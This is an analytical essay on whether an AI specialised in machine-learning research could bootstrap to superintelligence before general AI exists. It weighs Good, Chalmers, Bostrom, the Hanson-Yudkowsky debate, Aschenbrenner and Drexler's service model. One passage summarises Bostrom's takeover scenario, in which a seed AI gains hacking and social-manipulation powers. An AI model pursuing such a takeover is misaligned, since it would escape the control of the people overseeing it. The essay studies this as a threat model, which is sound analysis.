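# Can an AI specialised in machine-learning research lead to superintelligence before general intelligence exists?

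## The question and the terms it turns on

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from data, whereas older programs followed rules that people wrote by hand. Improving machine-learning programs is skilled technical work, and AI systems already do part of it by writing code, analysing papers and generating training data for the companies that build them. Writers on AI have asked where this could lead since at least 1965, when the British statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". In one possible answer, an AI becomes excellent at machine-learning research while it is still poor at most other work. It builds a better successor, which builds a better one still, and the series ends in superintelligence before anyone has built a machine with the all-round ability of a person.

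That claim has three links.

1. A narrow system can automate the research. The system in question is hypothetical: a specialised research system, highly able at machine-learning research and weak at most other work.
2. The automation speeds itself up. Better AI makes for faster research, which yields better AI, and this feedback loop has to outrun the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.
3. The result is broad. Whatever comes out at the end must be far better than the best humans at medicine, diplomacy and fiction as well as at training neural networks.

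The claim fails if any link fails. If the system can do only part of the research, people remain the bottleneck. If the loop slows down, it produces only a somewhat better research tool. If the loop runs at full speed but never extends beyond machine learning, it produces a superhuman machine-learning researcher, which would not be superintelligence.

If each link had an even chance of holding, the whole claim would have a one in eight chance if the links were independent, but they are not. The more a system knows about the rest of the world, the more plausible it is that it can do research and that its successors will be broad, but the less accurate it is to call the system "narrow". This makes the claim harder to defend, and the answer depends heavily on how the terms are defined.

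### What machine-learning research consists of

Eth and Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), describe a cycle that runs from formulating research questions and designing experiments to implementing, testing and refining new AI systems. (They call systems that could do all of it "AI Systems for AI R&D Automation", a term that leaves open how good such systems are at anything else.)

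A DeepMind project shows the stages. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) asked how large a language model should be, and how much text it should be trained on, given a fixed amount of computing. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had concluded in 2020 that extra computing should go mostly into larger models. To check this, the DeepMind team trained over 400 models, ranging from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on differing amounts of text. Developers usually lower the learning rate, the size of each adjustment, over the course of training. The earlier study had used a single schedule for runs of every length, which made short runs look worse than they needed to. Hoffmann and colleagues matched the schedule to the length of each run, and this choice turned out to matter a lot.

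The team then estimated the best balance between model size and amount of training text in three ways. All three indicated that the two should grow in equal proportion, so that if one doubles, the other should too. In the last and most expensive stage, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). This took the same amount of computing as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on far less text. Chinchilla did better than Gopher across a wide range of tests.

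Coding and running experiments look promising for a narrow system because the results can be checked quickly, by seeing whether a run crashes and whether the error falls. It is less obvious what one would train a system on to get it to decide that Kaplan's result was worth doubting.

Testing also bears on how broad the resulting system's abilities are. The researchers who tested Chinchilla on questions about law, medicine and history needed no training in those subjects, because other people had written the answer keys. A specialised research system could use answer keys in the same way, as long as suitable ones exist. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, lists an "Evaluation Problem" among the possible bottlenecks on the way to superintelligence: nobody knows how to build a practical test of general ability above the human level, and without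 one, improvement may stall or degenerate. Any AI researcher, human or artificial, would face this problem, but it seems worse for one that cannot itself judge work outside its own field.

The kind of improvement matters too. Forethought distinguishes new software that does roughly what the old software did with less computing from new software that does new things or does the old things more competently. The first kind lets developers run more copies of a narrow system but doesn't broaden what it can do. However, developers can also use the saved computing to train a larger model, and larger models have tended to have new abilities. GPT-3 was essentially a larger GPT-2, yet it could translate and write working code, while GPT-2's attempts were mostly incoherent. But GPT-3 was trained on text about a wide range of subjects, so it is a poor guide to what would happen if developers scaled up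 a specialised system.

### Narrow, general and superintelligent

Narrow AI is the older and easier notion. Ben Goertzel (2023) gives a rough test for it in *Generative AI vs. AGI*. If the context or task changes a little, people typically need to reprogram or reconfigure a narrow system before it works as well as it did.

The most widely used scheme for drawing finer distinctions comes from "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023). It separates performance from generality, which the word "intelligent" combines, and classifies systems on a grid of the two. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people who have the relevant skill. Generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard.

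| Performance | Standard | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT as of 2023 |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet in the paper |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet in the paper |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet in the paper |
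| Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, AlphaZero | None yet; this cell is superintelligence |

AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein better than the world's top scientists and does nothing else, so it sits at the bottom left. The claim about specialised research systems describes a route through this grid from near the bottom of the narrow column to the bottom right-hand corner.

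General intelligence, or AGI, means ability at or above the human level across most kinds of cognitive work. This is close to what Morris and colleagues call "Competent" general AI, the level they consider the best match for many existing definitions. Genewein and colleagues use the term similarly, for an AI roughly as able as the median human on most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence means ability far above the best humans across nearly all kinds of cognitive work. Genewein and colleagues require it to reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. AlphaFold and AlphaGo meet none of these definitions, because each is superhuman in only one field.

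A specialised research system is hard to place in the grid. Morris and colleagues reserve the narrow column for a "clearly scoped task or set of tasks" and give learning new skills as an example of what belongs in the general column. Machine-learning research involves reading, mathematics, programming, planning and, quite possibly, constantly learning new skills. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria for AI agents, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, criticise the grid for treating generality as a yes-or-no property and propose five degrees of it. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a "broad" column between narrow and general, for a diverse set of tasks across several domains. A capable research system probably belongs in that middle column, so allowing only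 two columns partly decides the question before any evidence is considered.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) measures generality by comparing an AI with a well-educated adult. It uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the standard psychometric model of human abilities, to score the AI on ten cognitive domains worth 10 points each: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, memory retrieval, vision, hearing and speed. An AI that matches the adult in every domain scores 100%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, scored 57%. These totals don't show how much scores vary between domains, a property that researchers call jaggedness. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage.

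For this question the profile is more useful than the total, and Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting it. Vision and hearing carry 10 points each, and 8 of the 10 points for working memory involve sounds or images, so a system that handled text perfectly but could neither see nor hear would score at most 72%. It would fall short of AGI on this scale. If it then built a superintelligence, the claim would technically be true, but a lack of sight and hearing is not what people who worry about specialised research systems mean by "specialised".

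Adding up the domain scores also lets a high score in one domain make up for a score near zero in another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recomputes the same results with geometric means, which multiply the scores together, so one score near zero sharply lowers the overall score however high the others are. This penalises the uneven profile a specialised research system would have. Morris and colleagues provide no test to go with their grid. They leave open which tasks count and what share of them a system must pass, saying only that the share will be very high and probably below 100%. The two approaches have since become more similar. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) builds on the grid, adds a taxonomy of cognitive abilities, and criticises existing efforts for lacking robust comparisons with human performance.

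The definition of general intelligence can settle the question by itself. Morris and colleagues recount that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig declared the leading language models of 2023 to be AGIs already, citing the range of topics the models could discuss and tasks they could attempt. By that standard, general intelligence already exists, and a specialised AI can no longer lead to superintelligence before it. Morris and colleagues reply that breadth without reliable performance is not enough, which seems right and is assumed in the question below.

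### Three senses of "narrow"

A system can be narrow in its training, narrow in its ability, or narrow only in its use.

A system is narrow in training if its developers gave it material from only one field. AlphaZero, for example, reached superhuman chess by playing games against itself. A system is narrow in ability if it does one kind of work well and most others badly, however it was trained. The two usually go together, but they need not. GPT-3 was trained on the single task of predicting internet text word by word, but that text covered many subjects, and the model learned to do many things. One would have to test whether an AI trained only on machine-learning papers and code would remain confined to machine learning.

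Narrow in use is the weakest sense, and probably the most common in practice. A company sets a general model to work on AI research, and the model keeps all its other abilities. Genewein and colleagues observe that specialisation in today's groups of AI systems is often superficial in this way, with a generalist model simply given a particular prompt. Morris and colleagues' principle is to rate a system by what it can do, regardless of what it is deployed to do. The psychometric definition is less clear here. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the definition does not state whether performance that depends on prompting is enough.

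The claim is about a system with narrow abilities. When a general model speeds up research at the company that built it, that is evidence about whether automating AI research speeds up further automation, and some evidence about which research tasks machines can do. It is very little evidence about whether a narrow system would have achieved the same, because no narrow system did the work.

A general language model with a great deal of further training on research tasks falls between these cases. It would have wide knowledge and exceptional skill in research. There is no agreed standard for how far its other abilities must lag before it counts as narrow. A workable test is to call it narrow if it falls below the median person on most kinds of cognitive work, and otherwise to call it an AGI with a speciality.

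### What "first" can mean

Superintelligence is broad by definition, so anything superintelligent can also do whatever an AGI can do. Read literally, the claim requires that no generally intelligent system exist until superintelligence does. That is very hard to satisfy, because a single cycle of the loop would have to go from narrow AI to superintelligence. Forethought raise the possibility that training each new generation of AI could take months. If each generation is only moderately better than the last, one of them will probably be an all-round, human-level model, perhaps running for a few months on a company's own servers without the public hearing of it. That model would still count as AGI, because the definition doesn't require deployment.

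Jaggedness could make that stage short. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks already, because abilities reach the human level at different times and a system isn't AGI until its weakest abilities get there. By then, its strongest abilities may be far beyond that level.

On the other reading, which leaves room for argument, the question is whether a generally intelligent system must exist before the loop starts or can appear along the way. Hendrycks and colleagues allow for the second possibility. They define "Recursive AI" as an AI that conducts the entire AI research and development lifecycle without human input, list it separately from AGI, and say that such types can arrive before or after AGI. They don't argue that a Recursive AI without general intelligence is feasible, and parts of their own account count against it. They compare a mind to an engine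 limited by its weakest components. They also doubt that long context windows, the usual substitute for long-term memory, are enough for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context, and a research project is one of those tasks.

Genewein and colleagues mostly assume AGI and ask what follows. They grant that systems below AGI may help accelerate AI research, and that weak forms of recursive improvement, such as automated searches for better network designs, are arguably at work already. If these count as starting the loop, it started without AGI and the answer is trivially yes. But people supplied the general intelligence in those cases by choosing the questions and judging the results. The important threshold is when research could continue without human researchers. It remains an open question whether a system could reach that threshold while still worse than an ordinary person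 at most other things.

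## The argument that skill at designing AI is enough

Several authors built up the argument for the claim over about sixty years. With all the pieces in place, it has four premises.

1. Designing AI is a skill that a machine can have to a superhuman degree while it lacks most others.
2. A machine with more of this skill can build a successor with more of it still, and the gains don't dwindle away over the generations.
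3. Enough of this skill brings the other abilities with it, or at least brings the ability to build machines that have them.
4. Nothing stops the machines, or the people running them, from using the skill in this way.

If all four premises are true, a machine without general intelligence can start a series that ends in superintelligence. The first three premises are the three links. The fourth covers wars, laws, shortages and unwillingness, any of which could halt an AI project whether its systems were narrow or general. I. J. Good did not need premises 1 or 3 because of how he defined his machine.

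### Which part of Good's premise does the work

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could then design even better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

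In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) explains the middle step. People are able to design the first machine that designs machines better than they do. Because that machine is the better designer, it can design something people couldn't, and therefore something better than itself. This step only requires the machine to surpass people at designing machines, so one that couldn't follow a court case or comfort a child would still set off the same series.

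The rest of Good's definition still matters because it guarantees that the machine has every skill, including whatever skills good design turns out to require. It also guarantees a broad result, since the series starts with a machine that is already broad. Anyone who drops the rest of the definition has to argue for both points separately, as premises 1 and 3.

Good's own research shows why premise 1 needs support. He thought that designing an ultraintelligent machine would require a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both, and he spent much of the paper on a theory of how groups of nerve cells represent meaning and memories. A machine able to take over that research would have needed to know a good deal of neuroscience and psychology. AI developed differently. DeepMind's Chinchilla team needed neither subject to work out how large a language model should be. So designing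 AI has arguably become a narrower skill since 1965, which supports the claim. It could become broader again if the next important idea came from outside machine learning.

### How able the first machine has to be

Good's machine begins above the human level. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2001) worked with a much lower starting point, which he called a "seed AI". *Seed AI*, an entry on the online forum LessWrong, defines the term as an AGI that repeatedly rewrites its own source code without human help. Such an AI would probably start with minimal intelligence and reach or pass the human level after many rewrites.

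A seed AI starts out weak and broad, which makes it different from a specialised research system, which is strong and narrow. "AGI" in this definition describes how the program works rather than how capable it is, since a program of minimal intelligence doesn't match people at most cognitive work.

Yudkowsky had in mind a general intelligence that could improve itself. In an email to a discussion list, Yudkowsky (2002) guessed that building general intelligence would take 80% of the effort of building a seed AI, making the system improve itself 10%, and making it friendly to people the other 10%. On that estimate, someone who tried to build only the self-improving part would skip most of the work. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky also warned against the classic AI research mistake of concentrating on skills that people associate with intelligence and neglecting the underlying processes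 that nobody notices because every human has them. A plan to build an AI that is good only at research could easily repeat that mistake.

His scheme allows superintelligence to arrive before general intelligence in one case. He describes "near-human AI" as roughly comparable to a person, possibly with some abilities well above the human level and some below. If self-improvement went very fast, he wrote, such AIs would exist very briefly, if at all. But the system would skip this stage because it improved so fast, not because it was specialised.

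Chalmers also says that the starting system could be far less intelligent than a person, provided it could build something significantly more intelligent than itself and its successors could do the same. His theoretical example is the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 design for a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the rewrite is an improvement. Nobody had built one when Chalmers wrote, and he saw large practical obstacles. Evolution is a possible second example, since creatures of little intelligence had more intelligent descendants through reproduction, variation and natural selection. It shows that a process without understanding can produce general intelligence, but it took so long that it is weak evidence about how much a designer would need to know to do so quickly.

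Chalmers says humanity is the clearest case of a system able to start the series, and it isn't obvious that anything less intelligent could. Humanity is generally intelligent, so the best available example of a system that could do the first machine's job is a general one.

### From design skill to everything else

Chalmers first restates Good's argument in terms of intelligence. On this version, there will be human-level AI, then AI more intelligent than any person, and then AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The last step depends on his proportionality thesis that an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

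This version is open to the objection that intelligence may not be a single thing. Chalmers therefore rebuilds the argument with two capacities, stating the second and third links more exactly than anyone had before. The first capacity, G, is self-amplifying, meaning that systems with more of it are better at creating systems with more of it. The second, H, is any capacity that people care about. Good's argument used intelligence as both G and H, whereas Chalmers gives programming ability as an example of G and some particular kind of reasoning as an example of H.

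To make "self-amplifying" precise, Chalmers writes G′ for the highest level of G that a system could give to something it builds. G is self-amplifying, relative to some starting system, under two conditions:

- The starting system can build something with more G than it has itself.
- Among its descendants, a system with k times as much G as another has at least k times as much G′.

Suppose people build a machine with δ times as much G as they have, where δ is greater than 1. By the second condition, the machine can give its successor at least δ times as much G as people gave the machine. The same reasoning applies to each later generation, so after n generations G has grown by a factor of at least δⁿ. A hundredfold increase takes 49 generations if each has 10% more G than the last, and 12 if each has 50% more.

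The second condition is again the proportionality thesis, and Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious threat to it. In his example, a 10% improvement leads to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, so the total gain never exceeds about 21%, however many generations follow. He still finds proportionality plausible, because modest differences in ability between people can make large differences to what they design. Thorstad replies in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that such assumptions about growth lack support, and that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom overcomes the case for scepticism. The second link depends on the size of the returns, which philosophical argument can't measure.

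The third link is Chalmers's condition on H. G "loosely tracks" H if, for any level of H, there is some level of G above which every system exceeds that level of H. This condition is weak, because a poor correlation between G and H only delays the result. Chalmers imagines a capacity that grows a hundredfold only when G grows a thousandfold. If G grows by 10% per generation, the hundredfold increase takes 73 generations, compared with 49 if the capacity grew as fast as G. The condition fails only if H stops rising, or never rises, however much G a system has.

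To produce superintelligence, G has to correlate in this way with nearly every cognitive capacity, including those that seem unrelated to programming. Chalmers calls failures to correlate "correlation obstacles". For example, a self-amplifying rise in programming ability might not improve a system's ability to solve scientific or social problems, or to make war or peace. People who do well at one kind of mental task tend to do well at others, but he warns that this pattern may not hold in artificial systems. He suspects that enough capacities will correlate with G to make an explosion interesting.

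He also gives a second route, which suits a specialised research system better. G can track H′, the capacity to create systems that have H, rather than H itself. A system that is bad at medicine might still be able to build a machine that is an excellent doctor, just as the people who built AlphaGo could not have beaten the Go champions it beat. The research systems could then all remain narrow, and the broad system would appear only when one of them built it. Chalmers allows for this when he says the capacity might turn up in "a line of offshoots".

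This route makes the claim worth taking seriously. Premise 3 sounds much more reasonable if it means that a brilliant designer of learning systems can design one that learns diplomacy than if it means that a brilliant programmer must become a brilliant diplomat. But the designer needs material for the system to learn from and, again, a way to evaluate its performance. Designers of a Go program can count its wins, but nobody can judge success in diplomacy nearly as quickly or with nearly as much agreement.

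This route also depends more on premise 4, because the research systems, or the people in charge of them, must choose to build an offshoot, whereas capacities that simply rise together require no decision from anyone.

Chalmers doesn't apply either route to a narrow starting system. In his formal argument, G must be self-amplifying "relative to us", so the first designers are human. He later discusses AI with deliberately restricted abilities, which would help with certain tasks but lack features such as autonomy. He says the best path to intelligence may be through general intelligence, and he adds that any explosion involving restricted systems would be correspondingly limited. His concern in that discussion is safety, and he doesn't explain why a limited system could not design an unlimited one. Still, his argument supports premise 1 less than it supports the other two.

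Nick Bostrom, also a philosopher, argues more bluntly that skill at designing AI leads to other skills. Chapter 6 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014) lists six "cognitive superpowers": intelligence amplification, strategising, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. A system that excels at the first, which includes AI programming, can raise its own intelligence and so acquire any of the others it lacks. In his scenario for an AI takeover, this happens when a seed AI becomes better at AI design than its programmers. Each improvement then makes the AI better at improving itself, and it goes on to develop the remaining superpowers.

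Here intelligence amplification is Chalmers's G, the other five superpowers are instances of H, and Bostrom asserts the correlation between them. That correlation is easier to accept if the system is general to begin with. Bostrom says that creating a machine with any one of the six superpowers appears to be "AI-complete", which means about as hard as creating a general intelligence. He finds it conceivable that someone could build a specialised engineering AI that excels at technology research and has no other skills, but says it isn't clear whether such limited systems are a practical possibility for long. Bostrom is therefore doubtful about premise 1, although he gives the strongest statement of premise 3.

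### Whether anyone can be good at innovation in general

The economist Robin Hanson made the sharpest attack on the argument when he debated Yudkowsky in a series of blog posts in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. "Foom" is slang for very rapid self-improvement.

Hanson began with an imaginary firm called UberTool. In his terms, one type of tool "aids" another if people use the first to improve the second. Tools can aid each other in a circle, so that A aids B, B aids C and C aids A. When the circle is short and the aid is strong, the whole set improves quickly. Hanson thinks such bursts usually end soon, and that at most three in human history have substantially changed the world economy's growth rate. UberTool believes it has found a set of tools that can produce another such burst. It will keep the important improvements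 to itself and use them to make its own tool developers more productive, until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that the firm had even a tiny chance.

UberTool's plan resembles the claim about specialised research systems. Under the plan, the firm is good at making tools for making tools, uses them to make better ones, and eventually dominates fields it never worked in. Anyone who would refuse to invest in UberTool but accepts the claim about AI has to explain why an AI would do better.

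Hanson also gave the real example of Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would rapidly improve one another. Engelbart's team built a working hypertext system, and in 1968 it showed the mouse, video conferencing and interactive text to an audience of computer professionals. Engelbart had understood before almost anyone else what the tools of the future would look like. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Its tools don't seem to have made it radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped the team much. He argued that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones accumulate in a large community of builders and users.

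Yudkowsky argued that a plan like UberTool's would need an innovation comparable to the appearance of animal or human brains, and that one on the scale of farming would be too small. He also pointed to "recursivity", his term for how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. He thought recursivity and the advantages that accumulate from earlier wins explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. Hanson answered that he wasn't sure he understood recursivity and didn't see why AIs would have a larger cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

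Yudkowsky developed the point later that month, arguing that the computer mouse made people more productive but did little to make them better at producing further gains in productivity. He thought the same was true of human progress in general. People have accumulated knowledge and invented science, but the brain that makes the discoveries is much the same as it was ten thousand years ago. An AI could also rewrite its own equivalent of the brain. He expected a process that feeds back on itself in this way either to die out or to accelerate explosively, because steady growth would need exactly the right rate of diminishing returns.

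Hanson didn't accept that this made AI different from earlier innovations. Those had also opened up new things to improve, he said, and had very rarely changed the rate of growth. Optimising compilers, which people have used for decades, support his caution. An optimising compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions that run faster, and it does this part of software improvement better than people can. A programmer can also run the compiler on its own source code. The compiler then works faster, but it produces the same translations as before, so running it on itself again gains nothing and no intelligence explosion follows.

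On premise 2, Yudkowsky's answer to the Engelbart example seems right but incomplete. Engelbart's tools left the researchers unchanged, while a specialised research system would be the researcher, so improving it would improve the source of the ideas. By 2013, though, Yudkowsky himself treated the size of the returns as an open problem. His answer also doesn't address Hanson's community of builders and users. A company could supply its own builders by running very many copies of a research system, but it couldn't get users that way. Doctors, lawyers and engineers find out that a tool fails in a hospital, a court or a factory, and a system that knows only machine learning can't stand in for them. The lack of such users would matter least while the tools were for machine learning and most when the series was supposed to become broad.

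Hanson returned to the subject in 2014, after reading Bostrom's book, and argued directly against premise 1. He held that "intelligence" is just a name for average ability across many mental tasks. In his view, human brains have this ability because they contain many specialised, well-tested modules, and useful software works similarly. Software innovation is one more mental task, and doing it well across a wide range of subjects would take thousands of good modules. He considered the reply that a project might specialise in innovation itself, or find a new theory of it, but doubted that anyone can usefully specialise in such a topic. He argued that to become much better at learning, a project would have to become much better at hundreds of particular kinds of learning.

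Hanson compared the idea of a single superintelligent project to a mistake that someone in the year 1000 might have made about industry. A person who knew only that industry was coming, that it would be powerful and that it involved iron and coal might have pictured a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it about in the town square. Hanson added that in nine years as an AI researcher he had never seen the choice of one reasonable architecture over another make a huge difference, and that getting many details right mattered far more.

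Hanson directed most of this against a *local* explosion, in which one project overtakes the rest of the world. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes his later description of such an explosion, in which one AI system and a small team, with resources that are tiny on a global scale, find a big innovation in the system's architecture. The claim about specialised research systems doesn't require one project to overtake the rest. It could come true across a whole industry, with several companies improving such systems and copying one another. Hanson's question about how one project could out-innovate everyone else would then no longer count against the claim.

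His point about innovation applies either way. If there is no general skill of improving software, only many particular skills, then a system good enough to take over AI research will already be fairly general. The record since 2014 fits this view poorly. GPT-3 picked up many abilities from one training task, without a separate project for each, so improving the training method does seem to improve many abilities together. A research system that is good only at improving training methods could then have very wide effects, as premise 3 requires.

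But this is awkward for the narrow version too. If better training methods tend to produce broad systems, a research system built with them will probably be better at other things as well. To keep it narrow, developers would have to restrict what it learned from, and they would have little reason to do that unless narrow training made it a better researcher or they wanted narrowness for its own sake.

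### Automating AI research and nothing else

Recent authors mostly no longer assume that one machine must begin the series. Ajeya Cotra, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence when GPT-4 was the leading model, thought the usual picture was too all-or-nothing. In that picture, people do all the research until someone builds a superintelligence, which then does all of it. She pointed out that researchers were already handing small tasks to language models, and that one she knew of had put off coding during a six-hour ChatGPT outage. Each generation of models can take on harder and more varied tasks than the last, so researchers delegate more and the next generation arrives sooner. After enough rounds, AI systems might be doing all the research.

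Cotra's account makes the second link easier to start than Good's or Bostrom's does, because no machine has to be a better designer than people before the acceleration begins. People supply whatever the models lack, and they supply less of it each time. But her account lends little support to a narrow route, because her models become useful by handling more types of task as well as harder ones. By the time they could do all of AI research, they might be good at much else. She thought it likely that AI would make people obsolete in other work soon after it had fully automated AI research.

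The best-known argument for concentrating on one occupation comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, who used to work at OpenAI. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argues that AI only has to automate AI research. This is his answer to sceptics, who often object that AI will struggle to automate everything because robotics is hard and biology needs laboratories. AI research takes place entirely on computers, and he calls the work fairly straightforward in the grand scheme of things. Some of the field's biggest advances look simple in retrospect, such as adding a layer's input back to its output, or the correction to Kaplan's scaling result that led to Chinchilla. Once AI can do the job, he argues, companies could run the equivalent of a hundred million researchers and perhaps make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year.

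He is right that the claim doesn't depend on robots or laboratories, and this answers many objections to the first link. But it doesn't follow that the system is narrow, because AI research can be a small part of the economy and still require a wide range of mental abilities, just as a novelist needs many abilities but only a desk. It is also weak evidence that a discovery was easy if it merely looks simple in retrospect. The flaw in Kaplan's result was easy to describe once someone had found it, but finding it required someone to suspect that it was there.

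Aschenbrenner starts from what he calls AGI, although he judges it mainly by whether it can do the work of an AI researcher. He allows that the first such systems may have limitations that keep them from fully automating other fields, but he expects automated AI research to remove those limitations quickly. This is Chalmers's second route, in which early systems that can't do the other work themselves build ones that can. Aschenbrenner gives reasons to expect a great deal of research in a short time, but he assumes that this research would remove every limitation.

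*AI Specialized in ML Training Could Create ASI* (artificial superintelligence), a short post on LessWrong, makes the narrow version of the argument. Its author notes that AlphaFold and AlphaGo are vastly better than people at protein analysis and Go, though neither has general intelligence and both need less computing power than current language models. The author argues that an equally efficient AI specialised in AI development would dramatically speed up progress, so superintelligence doesn't require general intelligence. The author, who describes themselves as a beginner on the site, can find no flaw in this argument but asks why, if it is correct, DeepMind built a program to play Go rather than one to develop AI.

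The analogy with Go partly holds. Superhuman play turned out not to require anything like a human mind, though before AlphaGo someone could reasonably have believed it would. In parts of AI research, as in Go, a computer can also check the score quickly.

However, the analogy assumes premise 1 by treating AI development as the same kind of field as Go. The rules of Go fit on a page and every game ends with a winner, so a program can play itself millions of times and learn from each result. Researchers have no such rules for choosing which question to work on next, and may need months to find out whether they chose well. The point about efficiency doesn't apply well to AI research either. AlphaGo could test an idea about Go by playing a game, while the Chinchilla team had to train hundreds of language models to test one about scaling. A specialised research system might be cheap to run and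 still need very expensive experiments, because it would study how to train large models.

The examples count against premise 3. As the post says, a Go-playing AI can only play Go. If AI development were like Go, the result would be a superhuman AI developer and nothing more. The argument survives this objection because AlphaGo's moves can't do anything outside the game, whereas an AI developer produces other AI systems, which might have abilities it lacks. The post doesn't examine this difference, but it gives more reason to believe in a broad result than the comparison with Go does.

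The author's puzzle has at least two possible answers. DeepMind may have built the Go program because Go is much easier to turn into a training problem than AI development. Or companies may have found that a general model with extra training in research works better than a specialised one. Either answer would count against the narrow route, because a specialised system would be hard to build in the first case and nobody would have a reason to build one in the second.

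## Objections to splitting general intelligence into specialised parts

The arguments so far are mostly about an AI researcher that is a single machine. A collection of machines might do the same job, each good at one part of the research and useless for anything else. That would make the first link easier to believe, because nobody would have to build one narrow system with all of a researcher's skills. But if the collection as a whole can do almost anything, it seems no less general than a single machine that can.

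### Research as a set of services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, makes the fullest case for a collection of specialised AI systems. Drexler calls his model "comprehensive AI services", or CAIS. A service is a bounded task, such as translating a document, that a system performs for a person or another program. The system takes an input, uses a limited amount of time and computing, returns an output and stops.

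Drexler argues that AI could take over AI research. He supposes that AI will gradually become able to do all the tasks that people do, including the parts of AI research that people still do. So AI will gradually become able to do all of AI research, and will speed up its own development along the way. The argument is valid, but it can't show that AI could take over research *before* other work, because its premise is that AI will take over everything.

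Drexler's account of research supports the narrow claim better. He describes the tasks as loosely connected and says that none of them requires "universal competence". One system could design training algorithms while another builds tests and another searches for better network designs. When he wrote, some programs already tuned hyperparameters, the settings (such as the learning rate) that developers choose before training starts. Others had discovered new rules for adjusting a network's parameters, or new ways to arrange its layers. People still had to define the range of candidates that each program searched, and Drexler expected that work to depend on human insight for some time.

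Services that develop other services matter most here. Suppose a hospital wants a program that nobody has built. One system would interpret the request and ask for clarification, another would propose a design, others would build and test the program, and another would monitor it in use and collect complaints for the next version. The finished program wouldn't contain the systems that made it, and those systems wouldn't have to rewrite themselves, since they could build better replacements for developers to install. The feedback loop would run through the whole collection of systems, much as people working in AI today improve one another's tools.

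Drexler pictures all possible tasks as a space in which similar tasks lie close together and each service covers a patch. A request that falls within a patch goes to that service, while one that falls in a gap goes to a slower system that trains a new service, using data and computing. An even slower layer of research systems tries out new designs and training methods. This account of the third link is more concrete than Chalmers's or Bostrom's, because it explains how skill at AI research would turn into skill at other things, by filling one gap at a time, on request. Filling a gap still takes suitable data and a way to measure success, so diplomacy is as much of a problem for Drexler as it was for Chalmers. Also, the first job he lists for the systems that develop services is modelling human concerns, which is not a narrow skill.

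OpenAI announced GPT-2 a month after the report came out, and language models have since developed in a direction that seems to favour single, broad systems. Drexler still holds to his model. His later essay, *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, argues that AI is already improving AI through thousands of specialised tools. Researchers once had to work out by hand, for each new family of networks, how a change to each parameter would affect the error. Automatic differentiation now does this for them, which has allowed many more people to work in the field. Newer tools choose hyperparameters with far fewer trial runs, or write faster code for graphics chips. Drexler thinks that removing any one bottleneck helps only a little, but that removing them all would be revolutionary. He also argues that no tool has to be general, because coordinating the tools is just one more task.

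But he also grants that language models now supply "a more integrated kind of generality", since they can interpret requests, propose solutions, use tools and evaluate results. His updated account therefore puts a broad system at the centre of a set of narrow tools. This plausibly describes how AI companies work, but it is a much weaker argument that they could do without a broad system.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev et al., 2025) applies a similar idea to AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that general ability might first appear in a group of agents with complementary skills, none of them an AGI by itself, and call this "patchwork AGI". Their main concern is safety, since most safety research has assumed that there is a single system to check.

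### Whether the collection is itself an AGI

As the name "patchwork AGI" implies, the group as a whole would be generally intelligent. Drexler thinks the same of his services. In his slides for a January 2019 workshop, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, he equates automated service development with general intelligence and jokes that the "C" in CAIS serves the same purpose as the "G" in AGI. He disputes the assumption that general intelligence must be a single agent pursuing its own goals, but he doesn't think superintelligence could arrive without general intelligence.

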